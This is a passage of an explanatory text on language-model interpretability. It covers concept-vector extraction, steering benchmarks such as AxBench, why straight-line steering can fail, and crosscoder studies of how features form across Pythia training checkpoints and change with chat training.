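Researchers can also start with a concept and look for its vector. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which appeared in *Science* in 2026, extracted vectors for 512 concepts. The method trains a non-linear predictor $f$ of a concept's strength, computes the gradient $\nabla f$ at each activation, and averages the matrices $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$. The concept's vector is the top eigenvector of this average, the direction along which the prediction changes most. If the prediction depended only on an activation's component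 along a "furry" direction, every gradient would lie along that direction, even if the relationship was non-linear. The vectors transferred across languages, so they probably do more than promote a few words of one language.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared vectors from different methods with simple alternatives on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer they tested. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 1.2 for ratings of 2, 1 and 1, and 0 if any rating is 0.

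| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| latent with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| latent chosen for good detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so a method can score well on detection without using much information about the model.

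A direction that detects a feature well can still be a poor one for steering. Suppose the first coordinate is fur plus formality, and the second is formality alone. A probe can isolate fur with the weights (1, −1). But adding fur without changing formality means moving along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also makes the text less formal. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found the reverse mismatch in some directions learned by fine-tuning, which were good for steering but unreliable for detecting the concept.

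Wu and colleagues found that, with every method, stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions. In earlier layers, very strong steering even made the concept less apparent.

Latents did poorly partly because of their automatic labels. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. Steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but still did worse than prompting. Their test covers only a selected minority of latents, but it suggests that a latent may fail a steering test because its label is wrong, rather than because the latent is useless.

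Prompting's advantage over steering matters to anyone who wants to control a model, but it is weak evidence about whether the model uses a feature. Gemma has been trained to follow instructions, and a prompt can work through all its normal computations, whereas steering forces a change at one point.

### When the straight line leaves the curve

Steering in a straight line also assumes that the points along the way represent something. On the earlier circle of days, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the line between them is (0.05, 0.22), near the centre of the circle, where there is no day. Steering along the circle instead would put the halfway point between Tuesday and Wednesday.

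Goodfire demonstrated the problem in a small model trained to predict the next image of a car in a valley, given the car's current state and whether it accelerates left or right. Activations for different car positions formed a curve. When the researchers fitted this curve and moved an activation along it, the predicted car moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activation in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled, or the car jumped to the position represented where the line crossed another part of the curve.

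The smooth movement is good evidence that the model uses the curve to represent position. The example has one physical variable and no text, so it can't show how often steering in a straight line fails in language models. The country and animal swaps in Claude worked often enough without following any curve. But if steering fails for a graded or cyclic concept, the straight path may be the cause.

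### Why an effect doesn't prove the label

Suppose the activations average (1.8, 1.2, 0.5) for furry things and (0.8, 0, 0) for hairless things. The difference is (1, 1.2, 0.5). Adding this vector makes the model write about fur, but it also adds "animal" and "barks". A judge who checks only for fur won't notice these additions, so "furry" will look like the right label.

Even if an intervention on a direction affects only one word, that doesn't show what the direction represents. A direction that makes a model write "fur" could represent furriness or could only promote that word, much as the neuron in Llama promoted "John" in texts about both passwords and the Gospels. To tell which, researchers need questions that the model would answer differently under each interpretation.

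Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap of the "France" direction with the "China" direction to questions about the capital, the main language and the continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. A direction that only promoted "Beijing" would have changed only the first answer. In the wider test, which also included months, animals and number words, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the original concept had been only weakly present along its direction. For number words, the researchers can't tell whether the model uses other directions or does the calculation in a different way.

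## Checkpoints: watching features form during pretraining

The swaps in Claude changed finished models, so they can't show when a model first represented spiders or France. Researchers study that by comparing checkpoints saved during training, which few developers publish. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 as models without public checkpoints. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, from the random weights at step 0 to step 143,000, so much of the evidence comes from this one family of fairly small models.

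### Matching latents across checkpoints

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint doesn't by itself show when a feature formed, because even two autoencoders trained on the same activations can have quite different latents, as Paulo and Belrose found. If the autoencoder for step 10,000 has a "furry" latent and the one for step 1,000 doesn't, the model may have learned the feature in between, or the two autoencoders may just have divided up the activations differently.

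In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by counting types of latents at each checkpoint instead of matching individual ones. Xu and colleagues start each autoencoder from the weights of the previous one, so latent 512 in one usually develops into latent 512 in the next. This also cuts the training steps for each later autoencoder to less than a twentieth. Reusing weights could make a model's development look more continuous than it is, although they report that autoencoders trained in the usual way behave similarly.

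Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, train one autoencoder on the final checkpoint and apply it to all earlier ones. This works only if features keep their directions. If "furry" has the direction (0, 1) early in training and (1, 0) at the end, a latent that detects (1, 0) gives zero for every furry animal at the early checkpoint, even though the model represents fur.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

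A crosscoder learns a single set of latents for several sets of activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it for comparing layers and models, and other researchers then applied it to checkpoints. They run the same text through every checkpoint $c$, which gives an activation $x^c$ for each. The encoder combines all of these into one list of strengths $f$, and each checkpoint has its own decoder:

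$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_e^c x^c + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat x^c = W_d^c f + b_d^c$$

Training lowers the total error over all checkpoints plus a penalty:

$$L = \sum_c \lVert x^c-\hat x^c\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{d,i}^c\rVert$$

Here $W_{d,i}^c$ is the vector that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction at checkpoint $c$. A latent is active on the same texts at every checkpoint, but this vector can differ from one checkpoint to the next. For a "furry" latent, the vectors might be:

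| Checkpoint | Decoder vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| step 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| step 1,000 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| step 10,000 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| step 143,000 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |

The feature appears by step 1,000. By step 10,000, it is twice as strong and its direction has rotated by 53°. After that, it weakens but keeps the same direction.

The penalty is why the decoder vector's length is zero before the feature exists. Suppose the latent has strength 1 on a text about a spaniel, and the model's activation at some checkpoint contains a "furry" component of length $r$. If the decoder vector points the same way and has length $\ell$, this latent adds $(r-\ell)^2+\lambda\ell$ to the loss. That is lowest at $\ell = r-\lambda/2$, or at $\ell = 0$ if $r < \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a component of length 1 gets a decoder length of 0.8, and a missing component gets 0. But a component of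 length 0.15 also gets 0, so a feature can exist for a while before the crosscoder detects it.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked the decoder vector lengths against linear probes. For each latent and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the latent was active. Longer vectors tended to go with lower probe error, with an average correlation of −0.87, so length is a good guide to how easily one can read a feature at each checkpoint, though not to whether the model uses it.

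Crosscoders share the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. For example, Michaud and colleagues raise the possibility that many latents represent the same common curves, leaving fewer for rarer features.

### Word statistics come first

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used every available checkpoint before step 10,000 and a dozen later ones. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 latents.

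Most latents belonged to one of two groups. Those in the first group existed at step 0, when the weights were still random. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Like the latents that Heap and colleagues found in randomised transformers, they mostly reflect which token the model has just received. Latents in the second group started to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at different times after that. Most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

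The loss falls rapidly before step 1,000, when few new latents have formed. To find out what the model learns in that period, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with two simple statistics, how common each token is and how often it follows the token before it. The predictions quickly came close to both. The training loss also approached the lowest value that a model could reach with these statistics alone.

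At this stage, a model would complete "The dog wagged its" much as it completes any other text ending in "its", like the transformer without layers described at the start. To do better, it has to use "dog" and "wagged", and the new latents appear roughly when it starts doing so. Ge and colleagues call the two stages a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. These names slightly exaggerate the contrast, because "the last token was 'its'" is also a property of the input that the model represents and uses.

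Around step 1,000, most latents also turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. Afterwards they turned more slowly. An autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint would therefore miss most features from before this change.

To measure superposition, Ge and colleagues used a score from the work on toy networks, which gives the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies. In the pentagon, the five features' scores add up to two, the number of dimensions. In the smaller Pythia model, the total over all latents first fell and then rose to about 70% of the model's 768 dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the latents from the random network get squeezed together to make room for new ones. The total also depends on the dictionary. It was a smaller share of the dimensions in the 6.9-billion-weight model, probably because that crosscoder had only 32,768 latents.

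The turning point came at about the same step in two more Pythia runs with different random seeds and in a version of GPT-2 that Stanford researchers trained, so it doesn't depend on one particular set of starting weights. It is unknown whether much larger models go through the same two stages.

### From single words to concepts

Inaba and colleagues studied six checkpoints, taken between step 10 and step 988,240, of a model with 1.8 billion weights trained mainly on English and Japanese. They trained an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on each checkpoint and classified the first 100 latents from each autoencoder by hand. For example, they counted a latent as token-level if it responded only to "cat" and as concept-level if it responded to both "cat" and "dog".

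At step 100, the example latents responded to seemingly random fragments of text. By step 10,000, many responded to a single word, such as "known" or the Japanese word for equipment. Concept-level latents became more common after that. One from the final checkpoint responded to descriptions of a substance's smell, colour or state in English or Japanese.

They also classified all the latents by language, counting a latent as English or Japanese if at least 90% of the texts that activated it most were in that language. Latents that mixed the languages were common at first, became rarer, and then became more common again. The early ones mixed languages because they responded to nothing in particular, and the late ones because they responded to a meaning that both languages can express, a difference that the percentages alone don't show.

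Xu and colleagues also found that concept-level latents formed later than token-level ones, in a Pythia model with 410 million weights. But their token-level latents were present from step 0, whereas Inaba and colleagues saw them increase during training. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, since Xu and colleagues studied layer 4 and Inaba and colleagues studied layer 12. Ge and colleagues found that latents from the random network were most common in the first two layers.

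These counts don't show which latents the model uses. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied which ones it uses for grammatical agreement, such as choosing "bark" over "barks" after "The dogs". A Pythia model with one billion weights was right about half the time after 128 million tokens, no better than guessing, and more than 90% of the time after four billion. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The last checkpoint is step 143,000, which puts the first two at about steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found.

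For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong verb}) - \log p(\text{right verb})$$

at each checkpoint, and divided the size of each change by the sum over the three. If the changes are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, for example, the shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Some of the latents they describe are:

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
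|---|---|---|---|
| the ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the ending "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| the noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relies more on particular words and endings early on, and more on grammatical classes later. The latent in the last row had almost no effect on the choice of verb until after the four-billion-token checkpoint, though the model may already have been able to recognise a preposition at that point. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing every latent, and they acknowledge that their labels are partly subjective.

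The model's accuracy hardly changed after four billion tokens, but the latents that produced it did. Ge and colleagues saw a similar turnover in the latents used for sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Latents for plural nouns appeared first, followed by latents for the phrase between the noun and the verb. Three of these later latents were each the most important for the task at different times. Removing a few dozen latents disrupted the model's performance at each stage. Test scores alone would not have revealed these changes, because a model can give the same answers while computing them differently.

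Bayazit and colleagues also studied BLOOM, a multilingual model, after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training. Early latents were often specific to one language, such as one for the English word "that". By the last checkpoint, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their ten most important latents for agreement than they had at the first. Hindi shared fewer with the other languages, and most of those responded to punctuation or brackets. These results support the order Inaba and colleagues found in a different model with a different method, but also suggest that the merging is incomplete for languages whose grammar differs more.

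### Sudden or gradual?

Ge and colleagues found both latents that appeared abruptly and latents that took a long time to reach full strength. Xu and colleagues concluded that most features form gradually. For each latent, they took the 25 tokens, in their contexts, that activated it most at the end of training. They then went back through the checkpoints and measured how similar the model's activations for those tokens had been:

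$$M = \text{average cosine among the 25} - \text{average cosine among random tokens}$$

Suppose the tokens are mentions of dogs, and their average cosine rises from 0.3 early in training to 0.8 at the end. If the average for random tokens is 0.2 throughout, $M$ rises from 0.1 to 0.6. For concept-level latents, $M$ typically started low, rose smoothly and levelled off. The latents' directions kept drifting even after their meanings had settled.

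The smoothness depends partly on the graph's scale. Xu and colleagues plotted training steps logarithmically, so steps 1,000 to 10,000 take up as much width as steps 10,000 to 100,000. A rise that spans the first interval looks gradual but takes up only 6% of training.

Sawmya and colleagues report much larger jumps. They applied their final autoencoder to a Pythia model with 12 billion weights as it processed exam questions on subjects from physics to history. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% at the end. In between, the share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps.

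The model is unlikely to have forgotten a third of its concepts and relearned them. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the representations may have been reorganised. An autoencoder that detects only the final directions would miss a feature whose direction had changed. They also found some activity for physics, mathematics, law, economics and philosophy from the first steps. This can't reflect knowledge of those subjects, because the weights were still almost random. Their autoencoder activates exactly one latent for every input, so some latent would be active regardless of what the model had learned.

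Crosscoders can make gradual changes look sudden too. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all responded to long passages of repeated text. Each appeared and disappeared abruptly, covering only its own part of training. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint used exactly one latent of this kind, but larger dictionaries divided the same period among more latents. The model probably had one feature all along, which gradually came to respond to slightly different texts. A crosscoder latent is active on the same texts at every checkpoint, so it can't follow such a change, or a neuron that grows from "iy" to "do it yourself". Ge and colleagues say that these splits are rare and mostly affect latents that are active very often.

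Even a feature that grows smoothly can seem to appear suddenly if it starts small enough. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, the mode for "dog against cat" takes 2.2 τ to grow from 10% to 90% of its final strength, however small it is at first. If it starts at 0.001, it reaches half strength at 3.45 τ. If it starts at a millionth, it takes twice as long to reach half strength, so the same rise looks more sudden after the longer wait.

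### Broad distinctions before fine ones?

The theory of Saxe and colleagues predicts that a network learns to separate animals from vehicles before it learns to separate dogs from cats. In the checkpoint studies, latents for single words appeared before latents for concepts, which looks like the opposite order.

Part of the conflict disappears once we distinguish what a model receives as input from what it learns. A "dog" latent at step 0 reflects only the word's embedding, as in the randomised transformers, whereas the theory is about which properties the network learns to predict from the word.

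The early statistical phase fits the theory quite well. Overall token frequencies apply to every text, much as the strongest mode in the table of properties captured what all four things had in common. More specific patterns come later. Ge and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 latents from 1 to 5. More complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in timing. Complexity is also different from breadth, since "animal" is broader than "spaniel" but not obviously more complex.

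The agreement results are harder to reconcile with the theory, since the useful latents went from "-ists" to all plural nouns for people. One reason could be that the theory assumes all things are equally common, whereas in real text a few common words and endings may improve predictions more at first than a broad class that includes many rare words. The dictionary could also be misleading. The latent for "-ists" may have absorbed a general "plural" direction, as the latent for "short" absorbed "starts with S". In that case, the model already distinguished singular from plural when the crosscoder showed only endings.

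None of these studies tested the predicted order directly. A direct test could train probes for "animal or vehicle" and "dog or cat" on every checkpoint, then evaluate them on words left out of their training. It could also check for the temporary mistake that the theory predicts, such as too high a probability for "meowed" after "The dog".

The order in which features form also doesn't show that one depends on another. In the larger Pythia model, latents that respond to the previous token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most latents for induction, which helps the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues note that this order fits earlier evidence that induction depends on information about previous tokens. But a feature could also form later simply because it is harder to learn.

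To test for dependence, researchers have to interfere with training, and the crosscoder studies only observed finished runs. Zucchet and colleagues did interfere, by giving new models the attention patterns of a partly trained one, and this removed the plateau before fact learning. Researchers could similarly suppress the "animal" feature early in training and see whether "has fur" forms on time, later, or not at all.

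### What chat training adds

After pretraining, developers train the resulting base model further to answer questions and follow instructions, which produces a chat model. A crosscoder can compare the two models the same way it compares two checkpoints. A latent with a long decoder vector in the chat model and none in the base model may represent something that chat training added.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, using a crosscoder with one million latents. Between four and five thousand latents were specific to each model, so about 99% were shared. Nearly all the shared latents also had similar directions in both. This suggests that chat training mostly reuses what pretraining built. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and couldn't readily interpret most of the latents specific to one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues likewise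 found, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that such latents tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things.

Some latents that look new may not be new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the usual penalty can produce false differences. One is the shrinkage in the earlier calculation, which can reduce a concept's decoder vector in the base model to zero even when the concept is weakly present there.

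The other is that the penalty doesn't discourage duplicates. Suppose both models represent "furry" with a vector of length 1. One shared latent at strength 1 has a penalty proportional to 1×(1+1) = 2. Two latents that are active on the same texts, one for the base model and one for the chat model, have a total penalty proportional to 1×1 + 1×1 = 2. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training loss is the same either way, and "furry" could wrongly end up on the list of concepts that chat training added.

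To see how often this happens, Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. They then checked whether each latent's chat direction could explain part of the base model's activations, either the part the crosscoder had reconstructed with other latents or the part it had missed. For most of these latents it could, which suggests they were not new to the chat model.

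A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest latents, with their number fixed on average across a batch of texts, largely avoided both problems. It has no penalty that shrinks weak vectors, and a pair of duplicates takes up two of the limited places when one latent would be enough. Most of its chat-only latents passed the test. They included latents for false information, personal questions to the model, and different reasons to refuse a request.

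The same caution applies to the pretraining studies. Bayazit and colleagues used the penalty that causes these problems, so some of their latents may have existed at checkpoints where they seem to be missing. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, but it affects weak latents similarly, which makes their check with probes more important.

Even a perfect list of new latents would leave out existing concepts that the model uses differently after chat training. In Claude, a few thousand shared latents had unrelated or even opposite directions in the base and chat models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses these concepts in a new way, but they haven't investigated this in depth.
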